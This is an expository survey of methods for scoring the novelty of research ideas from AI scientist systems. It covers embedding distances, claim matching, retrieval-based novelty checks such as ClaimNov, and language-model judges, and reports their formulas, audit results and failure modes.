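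d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This cosine distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. In the simplest version of the metric, a paper's novelty is its distance to the nearest earlier paper.

This example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. Suppose the new paper's vector is (3, 4) and the pool contains papers A at (4, 3), B at (0, 5) and C at (5, 0). Their cosine distances from the new paper are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.40, so the novelty score is the smallest, 0.04. Without A in the pool, the score would be 0.20, and with a copy of the new paper in the pool, it would be 0.

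Yin and colleagues compared such scores with a survey in which scientists rated their own papers. The scores correlated with discovering or identifying something new, such as a molecule or a phenomenon. They were largely unrelated to new explanations and had a weak negative correlation with new methods, materials and other creations. This seriously limits their use for evaluating AI scientist systems, most of which produce new methods.

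A second problem is that a given distance means different things in different fields. Papers on a crowded topic lie close together, so a distance of 0.2 may be large there and ordinary elsewhere. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, address this with relative neighbour density, which compares a paper with its surroundings:

1. Calculate D, the paper's average distance to its 50 nearest papers.
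2. Calculate the same average for each of its 100 nearest neighbours.
3. The score is the percentage of neighbours whose average is no larger than D.

For example, if D is 0.20 and five neighbours have averages of 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.30, the score is 60.

Wang and colleagues tested the metric on recent papers from a leading conference and a leading journal, which they labelled novel, and highly cited older papers from the same venues, which they labelled not novel. In computer science, a randomly chosen novel paper scored above a randomly chosen older one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, every novel paper was more recent than every older one, so ranking the papers by publication date alone would have scored 100%. The labels do make sense when novelty is judged against today's literature, because the field has absorbed the older papers. According to *NoveltyScope*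 (2026), the SchNovel benchmark of 15,000 paper pairs also assumes that the later paper is more novel.

Embeddings also reflect both a text's ideas and its wording. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), which measures embedding distances between titles and abstracts, therefore does not treat those distances as a complete test of innovation.

Claim matching compares smaller units. Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *NovAScore*, use a language model to split a document into short units that each convey one message. For each unit, the program retrieves up to five similar units from earlier documents. In the most accurate version, a unit is old if the retrieved ones together imply it. The document's score is

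NovAScore = (1/n) × Σ Nᵢ × wᵢ

where n is the number of units, Nᵢ is 1 if unit i is new and 0 if it is old, and wᵢ is its weight. Units that appear in a summary of the document have a weight of 1 and the others usually have less. With the settings for one of the test datasets, the lower weight is 0.7 when half of the units are in the summary. Suppose a paper has two main claims and two minor ones. If one main claim is old, the score is (1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.60. If one minor claim is old instead, it is 0.675.

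The most accurate version agreed with human annotators on 94% of units, but the units came from 32 news articles. Scientific claims are often harder to match because two papers can describe the same mechanism in different terms.

### Testing metrics by changing the pool

Nobody has a list of papers with their true novelty, which makes these metrics hard to validate. Liu and Zhai avoid the problem by scoring the same paper against two different pools and checking whether the score moves in the right direction. Their benchmark has three axioms, each with several tests:

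- **Redundancy:** The score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper. The tests add an exact copy, a paraphrase, or between 25% and 100% of the paper's claims, either spread over different pool papers or gathered in one.
- **Relevance:** The score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant. The tests replace the pool with papers from a neighbouring or distant topic, or remove the papers that the tested paper cites.
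- **Temporality:** The score should fall as the pool moves later in time. The tests divide the pool into four periods with equal numbers of papers, or use papers published after the tested one.

Liu and Zhai sampled 100 papers from each of ten AI research topics in language, vision and biomedicine. The topics had about 1,200 to 1,900 papers each, and each paper's normal pool contained the papers on its topic published before it.

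Liu and Zhai tested ten systems. Four use embeddings: Yin and colleagues' nearest-paper distance, relative neighbour density, SemNovel and FastTextLOF. NovAScore matches claims, The AI Scientist's judge and RAG-Novelty prompt a language model, and AutoResearchClaw's check compares keywords and titles. OpenNovelty and a tournament between papers give no score, so Liu and Zhai tested them only on redundancy. The table shows the share of papers for which each of the other eight passed, with an unchanged score counted as a failure.

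| System | Copy added | Paraphrase added | 25% of claims added | Distant topic | Cited papers removed | Later papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-paper distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Relative neighbour density | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| SemNovel | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| FastTextLOF | 0.52 | 0.50 | – | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
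| NovAScore | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| AI Scientist judge (three topics) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first two metrics detect copies and paraphrases almost perfectly, but pass only 66% and 53% of the tests when a quarter of the paper's claims are spread over the pool. Nearly all the failures are unchanged scores, so the low pass rates reflect insensitivity to scattered claims rather than random scoring. Relative neighbour density moved the right way for 53% of papers, stayed the same for 44% and moved the wrong way for 3%. The nearest-paper distance can change only if a single pool paper becomes closer than the previous nearest one, and adding one claim to a pool paper often doesn't bring it that close.

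NovAScore, by contrast, misses about a quarter of exact copies, but its average score falls by about the same amount whether the claims are spread across several papers or gathered in one. Liu and Zhai ran it with a smaller language model than its developers had used, which may have lowered its results. SemNovel's 0.05 on distant topics is also misleading, because the program redraws its map of the literature for every pool. With a fixed map, it passed at least 99% of these tests.

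The tournament ranks papers by asking a language model which of two is more likely to have been accepted at a conference. A paper's rank usually dropped when Liu and Zhai added a copy of it, but it dropped about as often when they added an unrelated paper. OpenNovelty, which checks individual contributions against retrieved papers, identified every exact duplicate, at least 96% of paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the cases with scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unchanged pools. It uses about half a million tokens per paper, so Liu and Zhai tested it on only 100 papers.

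No system reliably scored a paper lower against later work than against the newest earlier work. The test assumes that later papers incorporate the tested paper's contribution, but they may not have had time to, since the later pool extended a median of only 232 days. However, the systems did no better on the 22% of papers that the later pool cited. Liu and Zhai suspect that the metrics detect a text's era more than its content.

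They also collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score in 25% of cases and the relative-density score in 34%. The named work was typically the eighth-closest paper in the pool, so the embedding placed it nearby but the metric did not reflect it. A person who reads the 20 nearest papers would find the named work more than half the time.

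Liu and Zhai stress that passing all the tests would not prove that a metric is good, because the axioms are necessary but not sufficient conditions. The pools they use are also much smaller than the real literature.

### Reviewers' novelty scores

Another way to test a metric is to compare it with human ratings. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, asked its reviewers to score technical and empirical novelty in 2022 and 2023. For each score, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which the reviewers agreed. Seven of the eight metrics had correlations between −0.20 and 0.18 with the ratings. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, had correlations of 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty, although it had missed most of the exact copies in the pool tests.

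Liu and Zhai conclude that the reviewers' scores are confounded with quality. Almost all the low-rated papers were rejected, and most of the high-rated ones were accepted. RAG-Novelty's correlation disappeared when only accepted papers were included.

That disappearance is weak evidence, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group, so their ratings varied little. Even a perfect novelty metric would probably correlate much less with such similar ratings. In a more convincing test, Liu and Zhai replaced the information that RAG-Novelty had retrieved about each paper's neighbours with information retrieved for another paper chosen at random, and the correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. The language model was evidently rating the title and abstract, perhaps drawing on its own knowledge of the field, so a metric can agree with reviewers without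 using the reference pool.

### AI-generated research traced to earlier papers

Human experts can also miss an old idea if they are not looking for one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The 50 documents comprised 36 new proposals on the experts' own topics, four published examples from an earlier study of AI-generated ideas, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the whole method corresponds to that of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part combined two or three earlier works.

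The experts gave 18 of the documents (36%) a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24%; 95% confidence interval 14% to 37%). These included three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist. In another case, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" matched a published method step by step, but used the term "resonance graph" instead of the original "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the match.

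The instruction to presume plagiarism may have pushed the scores up, and the original authors lowered four of them by at least two points. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. Gupta and Pruthi didn't have them check human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI-generated ideas lack novelty more often than human ones. It also can't show whether the model copied a method or rediscovered it, though the method wouldn't be novel in either case.

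Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers to test automatic detection. Given both the copy and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies. When it had to search for the source itself, the rate fell to 51.3%. The main difficulty was finding the right paper, so the choice of reference pool matters. The test contained only copies, so it does not measure how often a detector would wrongly reject an original idea.

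### Human and model ideas compared as sets

Ideas that each pass a novelty test can still be very similar to one another. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine language models. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it, gave the models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then classified every idea by motivation and method, with seven categories for each.

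Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. They measured the gap between two distributions P and Q as

distance = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of ideas in category c. The result is the share of ideas that would have to change category for the distributions to match. For motivation, the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still 0.348 away from the human distribution.

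They also measured how evenly each source's ideas were spread over the categories:

evenness = −Σ P(c) × log P(c) / log 7

This measure of variety is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into the same one. For motivation, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored 0.55 to 0.76. Letting a model reason for longer made its ideas less varied in both cases tested. For Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

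Some of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams and had survived experiments and peer review, while each model produced first drafts in response to one prompt. One research team's first drafts might also be less varied than a whole field's publications. The results don't show that the model ideas were old, because a combination of two known methods can be new.

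### Whether novelty can be a distance

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) objects that novelty, significance and contribution are "socially and temporally situated". Whether an idea counts as good depends on a field's standards, the timing and the available evidence. An idea that sounds original can therefore get a high automatic score even if it is impractical, unimportant or not meaningfully different from earlier work.

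Part of the objection is about whether an idea is practical or important, which is a separate question from whether it is new. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) defines novelty as departure from existing knowledge and treats a community's recognition as a sign of usefulness. It also points to works that were recognized only after a long delay. If novelty required recognition, such a work would have become novel years after its publication, although nothing in it had changed. The cut-off date of the reference pool sets the point in time at which novelty is judged.

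The point about meaningful difference is stronger, because a distance between texts reflects every difference in wording or topic, while researchers in the field decide which differences amount to a contribution. Changing one term in a training objective could be a breakthrough and barely alter the abstract. Distances do reflect some of this judgement. In Bhushan and colleagues' study, three annotators rated how far 300 solutions departed from the agent's earlier ones, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the distance to the nearest earlier solution. But comparing solutions within one run takes less knowledge of a field than judging a paper against its literature.

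The objection therefore applies to defining novelty as a distance, but not to defining it relative to a reference pool. An evaluator can use distances to find the closest earlier papers, then have an expert in the field decide whether the work's differences from them are a contribution.

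## Novelty checks that compare an idea with retrieved papers

An AI scientist system can produce hundreds of ideas before a person reads any of them, so it needs an automatic way to find the earlier papers closest to each idea and check whether they already contain it. Typically, a language model turns the idea into search queries, a database returns papers, the model compares them with the idea, and a rule turns the comparison into a verdict on novelty.

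### A known technique that passed as new

In each round of The AI Scientist's novelty check, the model receives up to ten results from Semantic Scholar, with details such as the title, abstract and year, and then either decides whether the idea is novel or writes another query. Beel and colleagues found that this check accepted all 12 ideas in their test as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known technique that splits each batch of training examples into smaller groups. Another, which they had supplied themselves, was e-fold cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy with fewer training runs. Earlier papers listed on Semantic Scholar describe it under that exact name.

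Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check's errors on its reliance on keyword matching. That may explain some of them, but a keyword search for "e-fold cross-validation" finds the earlier papers, so in that case the model either searched for something else or misjudged what it found. Beel and colleagues also concede that some of the ideas may have been new to recommender systems, which a yes-or-no verdict can't show.

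### Where each step fails

Search queries usually use the idea's own vocabulary, so they can miss a paper that describes the same method in other words. In Gupta and Pruthi's test of disguised papers, GPT-4o recognised 89.0% of the copies when it was given the source and 68.5% when it had to search. Assuming it also recognised 89.0% of the copies whose sources it retrieved, its search found about 77% of the sources. The same calculation gives about 58% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the copies and could identify 32.7% of them from memory. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies submitted to it.

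A broad search returns too many results. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a check for finished papers, reports that its searches typically return 800 to 1,000 results per paper and that 40 to 80 remain after filtering for quality, duplicates and date. The ranking of these results matters a great deal because a model usually compares the idea with only the top few.

The comparison normally uses titles and abstracts, and its outcome depends on what counts as a match. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) presents CoI-Agent, which rejects an idea only if a retrieved paper is nearly identical to it. The system then revises the rejected idea and checks it again. Revision can make the idea more original, but a reworded copy of an existing paper can also pass the check and end the loop.

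Finally, the decision rule can magnify small errors. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used a filter that compares a proposal separately with each of the ten most similar papers and rejects it if any match. If each comparison independently had a 5% chance of a false match, this rule would reject about 40% of new ideas. In practice, the filter removed only about 1% of proposals, according to Gupta and Pruthi, and the unoriginal "Semantic Resonance" proposal passed.

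### The Idea Novelty Checker

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* introduced the Idea Novelty Checker, which ranks the papers it retrieves in two steps. It searches by keyword and for passages similar to the whole idea. It then uses embeddings to keep the 100 closest papers, and a language model reranks them by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. Another model call compares the idea with the top ten, guided by 15 expert-labelled examples.

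The new checker's verdicts matched the experts' on 26 of 32 test ideas, an accuracy of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.91). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. The AI Scientist's prompt, given the same ten papers per idea, had an accuracy of 0.47 and a kappa of 0.05. It reached no decision on 18 ideas, which were counted as "not novel". The prompt from Si and colleagues' 2024 filter had an accuracy of 0.78 with GPT-4o, one fewer match than the new checker. The people who labelled the test ideas had also supplied the new checker's examples, which gave it an advantage.

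A separate test used 58 ideas known not to be new. The full system rejected 90% of them, but a version that reranked papers by general relevance rejected only 14%. The two versions' top-ten lists shared about eight papers on average, so for reranking to explain the gap, the two papers that differed would usually have to include the decisive one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 90% isn't an overall accuracy, since a check that rejected every idea would score 100% on this test.

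Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, applied a similar design to 182 finished conference submissions. Their system agreed with reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. However, the researchers had designed the system's prompts using reviews of the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, rephrased the reviewers' comments and judged whether the two agreed.

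### An audit with copies and new ideas

A useful test has to measure both kinds of error, missed copies and rejected new ideas. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, published in October, audited seven existing checks and a new one of their own, ClaimNov. They gave each check a proposal and a fixed pool of earlier papers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in every check that needs one. They built four datasets:

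- **Disguised papers.** Sonnet 4.6 rewrote conference papers from after March 2026 as new proposals. It made four versions of each, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring that a hurried reader would take for an unrelated idea. The pool contained the source and up to 19 older papers. The main results cover 380 disguises of 95 papers.
- **Later-realised ideas.** Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the pool. Liu and colleagues used 400 of these, which a check should accept.
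- **Disputed claims.** These 160 proposals come from conference submissions in which a reviewer attributed a contribution to a specific earlier paper. A check should find that paper, but one disputed contribution doesn't make the whole proposal old.
- **Hybrids.** Sonnet 4.6 inserted a contribution from a pool paper into each of 100 later-realised ideas. A check should accept the proposal and name the paper.

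The catch rate is the share of disguised papers that a check rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of later-realised ideas that it rejects. Their difference is

J = catch rate − false-alarm rate

A perfect check scores 1, and one that rejects copies and new ideas equally often scores 0. Liu and colleagues also removed the source paper from each pool and reran the check on the disguised copy. The check should now accept the copy, since it is new relative to the remaining papers. The drop in the rejection rate, Δ, measures how much the verdict depended on the source.

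| Check | Disguises rejected (of 380) | Rejected after removing the source | False-alarm rate | J | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Si and colleagues (2024) | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | −0.10 | 0.21 |
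| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 379 | 38 | 11.5% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy, but it also rejected 359 of the 380 disguised copies after the source was removed, so its verdict depended little on whether the source was present. AutoResearchClaw's check compares words, and it caught 90% of the disguised copies that changed only the voice and none of the others. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI Scientist-v2 have no accept-or-reject rule of their own, so their results partly reflect choices by Liu and colleagues. With its best threshold, ScholarEval would have caught 359 copies, with a false-alarm rate of 29.5%.

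The AI Scientist's check accepted everything in Beel and colleagues' test but rejected more than half of the later-realised ideas here. Beel and colleagues' version used GPT-4o and had to find the right papers in a database of millions, while this one used a different model and searched small pools of closely related papers. Si and colleagues' filter also became stricter, going from removing about 1% of proposals to rejecting 96%. The strictness of a check therefore depends heavily on the model and the papers it is given, and a developer who changes either needs to measure both error rates again.

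On the disputed claims, ClaimNov rejected 3% of the proposals whose original papers the conference had accepted, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent and 53% for The AI Scientist. It also accepted 91 of the 100 hybrids, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. It was much worse at naming the earlier paper. It ranked the reviewer's paper first for 21% of the disputed proposals, while choosing the pool paper with the closest embedding was right for 37%. On the hybrids, it named the inserted paper 25 times, compared with 74 for a standard keyword ranking.

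### How ClaimNov reaches a verdict

ClaimNov assesses each of a proposal's contributions separately before assessing the proposal as a whole. For example, a hypothetical proposal might be to train a speech recogniser on a phone with a fixed battery budget, skipping recordings that the model already transcribes confidently. The predicted result is that this will halve the energy used without reducing accuracy.

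1. A language model extracts one to four claims and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. This proposal has a problem, a method and a result.
2. For each claim, the program uses embeddings to retrieve the closest claims of the same type from the pool, with at most one from each paper. It retrieves at least ten if the pool has enough, but the example uses three.
3. A model rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). The program converts level ℓ into a score e = (ℓ − 1)/4, so level 1 becomes 0 and level 5 becomes 1.
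4. The program sorts the scores from highest to lowest and combines them, giving each score half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

| Claim | Weight | Levels of the closest earlier claims | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem: training within a battery budget | 0.4 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.21 |
| Method: skipping confident examples | 0.2 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.61 |
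| Result: half the energy, same accuracy | 0.3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.36 |

For the method, the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the coverage is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.0625)/1.75 = 0.61. The weighted average over the three claims is 0.35, so the proposal's novelty score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

5. Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their closest matches and the abstracts of up to eight matched papers. It rejects the proposal only if one paper addresses substantially the same core problem with the same core approach. Here it should accept the proposal and note that an earlier paper largely covers the method.

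ClaimNov's novelty score doesn't decide the verdict, and it would be hard to interpret alone. If one paper covers a claim completely and the other nine retrieved claims are unrelated, the claim's coverage is only about 0.50. One disguised paper that ClaimNov correctly rejected had a novelty score of 0.52, while a real conference paper that it accepted scored 0.71. When Liu and colleagues replaced the final judge with fixed thresholds, the check caught 349 copies instead of 367.

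They also tested what the claim analysis adds. When the judge read the eight closest abstracts instead, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. When the check rejected any proposal with an established central claim, it caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. Most research builds on something known, so a check that requires every central claim to be new will reject a lot of ordinary good work.

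### What a rejection means when copies are rare

The false-alarm rate matters more when most ideas are new. If a share p of all ideas are copies, the share of rejected ideas that are copies is

p × catch rate / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are copies. With the rates from the audit, the checks would give these results:

| Check | Copies rejected | New ideas rejected | Total rejected | Copies among the rejected |
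| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist | 100 | 466 | 566 | 18% |
| Si and colleagues (2024) | 100 | 864 | 964 | 10% |
| CoI-Agent | 97 | 34 | 131 | 74% |
| ClaimNov | 97 | 14 | 110 | 88% |

The AI Scientist's check would reject 466 new ideas to remove 100 copies. ClaimNov would let about three copies through but reject only 14 new ideas. The AI Scientist's stricter check could be the better choice if ideas cost almost nothing to generate and each experiment is expensive.

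The share of ideas that are copies is uncertain. If it matched the 24% from Gupta and Pruthi's study, 38% of the ideas The AI Scientist rejects and 95% of those ClaimNov rejects would be copies. Newer systems may copy less. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that proposals from language models overlapped with earlier literature less than human papers from 2026 did, especially in their approaches and research plans. If only 2% of ideas were copies, these figures would drop to 4% and 57%.

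### How far the audit's results extend

Liu and colleagues designed both ClaimNov and the test on which it scored highest, and its lead over CoI-Agent is small. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms and four of ClaimNov's six involved ideas generated from the same paper. After accounting for such clusters, the difference in J on whole proposals is 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11), which is not statistically significant. ClaimNov's final call to the judge costs about a quarter as much as CoI-Agent's check. But in a small pilot with about 180 papers per pool, ClaimNov cost 8.7 cents per accepted idea, compared with 4.7 cents for CoI-Agent.

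The fixed pools barely test search, because the source of each disguise was among at most 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 of the hardest disguises, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 with the larger pools, but it also rejected eight after the source was removed, while ClaimNov rejected one. A database of millions of papers would be much harder to search than either pool.

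Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises and the ideas that it later judged, and a model may treat its own text differently. With two judges from other developers, ClaimNov's J was 0.83 and 0.81, so most of its performance doesn't depend on using the same model to write and judge. The benefit of the claim analysis was less consistent, as one of these judges did slightly better with the abstracts alone (J = 0.86).

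A human audit of the labels raises the most serious doubt. Annotators compared 45 of the later-realised ideas with the closest earlier papers and judged that 17 had already been done. ClaimNov had rejected none of these, CoI-Agent two and The AI Scientist 11. Opus 4.6 had matched 15 other generated ideas to an existing paper, and the annotators confirmed that nine were repeats. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieves ten claims rejected one of these nine. In total, ClaimNov caught only one of 26 repeats that had arisen without deliberate copying.

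The sample is small and deliberately included doubtful cases, and only one person judged each idea. But if ClaimNov caught natural repeats at that rate, it would reject about four of the 100 repeats in the earlier example along with 14 new ideas, so most of its rejections would be wrong. Its 97% catch rate applies to proposals that restate one paper's whole contribution. A generated idea more often shares a paper's main contribution and changes the details, and a judge that looks for substantially the same work can accept it as new.

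### What a search cannot find

Even a perfect comparison covers only the papers that the search can reach. Of the 3,000 ideas that Liu and colleagues generated, 407 had no contribution established in the pool but at least one that appeared in papers published after March 2026. Some of that research was probably under way when the pool closed, but no literature search could have found it. Researchers also rarely publish failed attempts, so an idea that several groups have tried and abandoned can look new.

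A novelty check can miss public work that isn't in the database it searches, such as a thesis, a company report, a code repository or a paper in another language. New papers may also take time to appear in the index. Searching several databases reduces these gaps. If the check reports which databases it searched, when, and with which queries, readers can see what it could have missed.

Work from another field is harder to find because it may share almost no vocabulary with the idea. Embeddings help when similar descriptions use different words, but they help less when a statistician and a machine-learning researcher present the same formula as the solution to different problems. A check that reads only titles and abstracts will also miss a method that appears only in a paper's body or appendix, even if the search returns that paper.

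## Language models as judges of novelty

Most systems that generate ideas assess novelty just by prompting a language model, often without giving it any papers for comparison. ClaimNov compares each claim with earlier papers, but a language model still makes the final judgment.

Evaluators use two formats. In pointwise judging, the model is given one idea and either scores it or decides whether it meets a standard, such as being novel enough for a leading conference. In pairwise judging, the model is given two ideas and picks the more novel one. The pairwise format avoids setting a standard, but it can't show that either idea is new, since the model must pick one even if both are copied. Models also tend to favour an idea because it appears first or second, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders.

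A reliable judge should agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. It should also give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. The second condition is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They took their labels from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading in 47 of 50 cases. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if the opposite was true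 on every point. This gave 154 novel and 145 less novel papers. The judges read only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

In a second dataset, each novel paper competed with an idea generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the research area and had one attempt. Six models then judged the pairs, giving three verdicts in each order, and the idea with more votes won. The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time. The biggest effects came from the wording of the pairwise question, which had these versions:

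- **Criteria:** Which idea is more novel? The instructions define novelty and warn against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods.
- **Reviewers, "novel":** Reviewers found one idea novel and the other not. Which was the novel one?
- **Reviewers, "more novel":** Reviewers found one idea more novel than the other. Which was it?
- **Plain:** Which idea is novel?

The table shows how often each judge chose the human idea over the generated one, with ties counted as half.

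| Judge | Criteria | Reviewers, "novel" | Reviewers, "more novel" | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 71.8% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 62.7% | 45.8% |

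Removing the sentence about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%). At most 19 of these changes involved a tie, so the model switched from one idea to the other on at least 67 pairs. If ties count as wrong, its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points.

One objection is that the two questions differ in meaning. A judge's prediction of what reviewers thought can differ from its own assessment, and the mention of a conference may lead it to look for the real submission instead of the more novel idea. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not equivalent, although a researcher could reasonably choose any of them. When they rewrote all the ideas in a common format to hide differences in style, the gap for GPT-5.4 grew to 68 points. However, the content may still have revealed which idea came from a real paper.

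The two questions that mention reviewers are a fairer test because they have the same right answer. Changing "novel" to "more novel" lowered the accuracy of all six judges by 13 to 32 points. On pairs of human papers, the same change reduced accuracy by at most 4.2 points, so a developer who tested a judge only on published papers would have missed the problem.

Removing the warning about haphazard combinations also made every judge choose the generated idea more often. This result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that language models propose combinations of existing work far more often than human researchers.

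### Why more reasoning and retrieved papers helped little

Reducing the judges' reasoning effort from high to low usually made no clear difference and lowered their performance by at most 7 points. Adding five related abstracts improved some judges' performance by up to 16 points and had little effect on others.

The researchers read ten cases in which adding the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In some, the judge matched each part of a novel idea to a different paper and dismissed a combination that reviewers had called new. In others, it had correctly identified a generated idea as a broad mix of known parts, but reversed its verdict because none of the five papers covered the whole idea. This second error is partly due to the small reference pool, since the instructions were to judge novelty relative to the supplied papers.

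For pointwise judging, Sternlicht and colleagues measured performance with F1, which for each category is

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

Here "predicted" is the number of ideas the judge put in the category, "actual" is the number that belong there, and "correct" is the number the judge put there that do belong. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the categories. On the dataset with generated ideas, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 with unlimited web searches. Opus 4.6, given five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

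The researchers also tested two dedicated novelty checks with Opus 4.6. The AI Scientist's check scored 0.77 and the Idea Novelty Checker 0.64, while a simple prompt with low reasoning effort scored 0.85 at a small fraction of the cost. But the dedicated checks look for overlap with earlier papers, while the labels reflect whether reviewers considered a contribution original enough for a top conference. An idea with no close match in the literature can still fail to meet that standard.

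### Whether the generated ideas are less novel

The accuracies in the table are correct only if every generated idea is less novel than the paper it is paired with. This is plausible, since the papers were among the best at the conference and the ideas were first drafts by an older model. To check it, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was human. The sample included 25 pairs that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, because the assumption was most likely to be false for those. The professor chose the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

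This supports the assumption, but it is one person's opinion, and that person may have recognised the style of a language model. The assumption is also less reliable for stronger generators.

The instability finding doesn't depend on the labels being correct, because a judge that picks a different idea from the same pair each time is wrong at least once, whichever idea is more novel. If every label were wrong, GPT-5.4's scores of 94.8% and 45.8% would become 5.2% and 54.2%, still 49 points apart.

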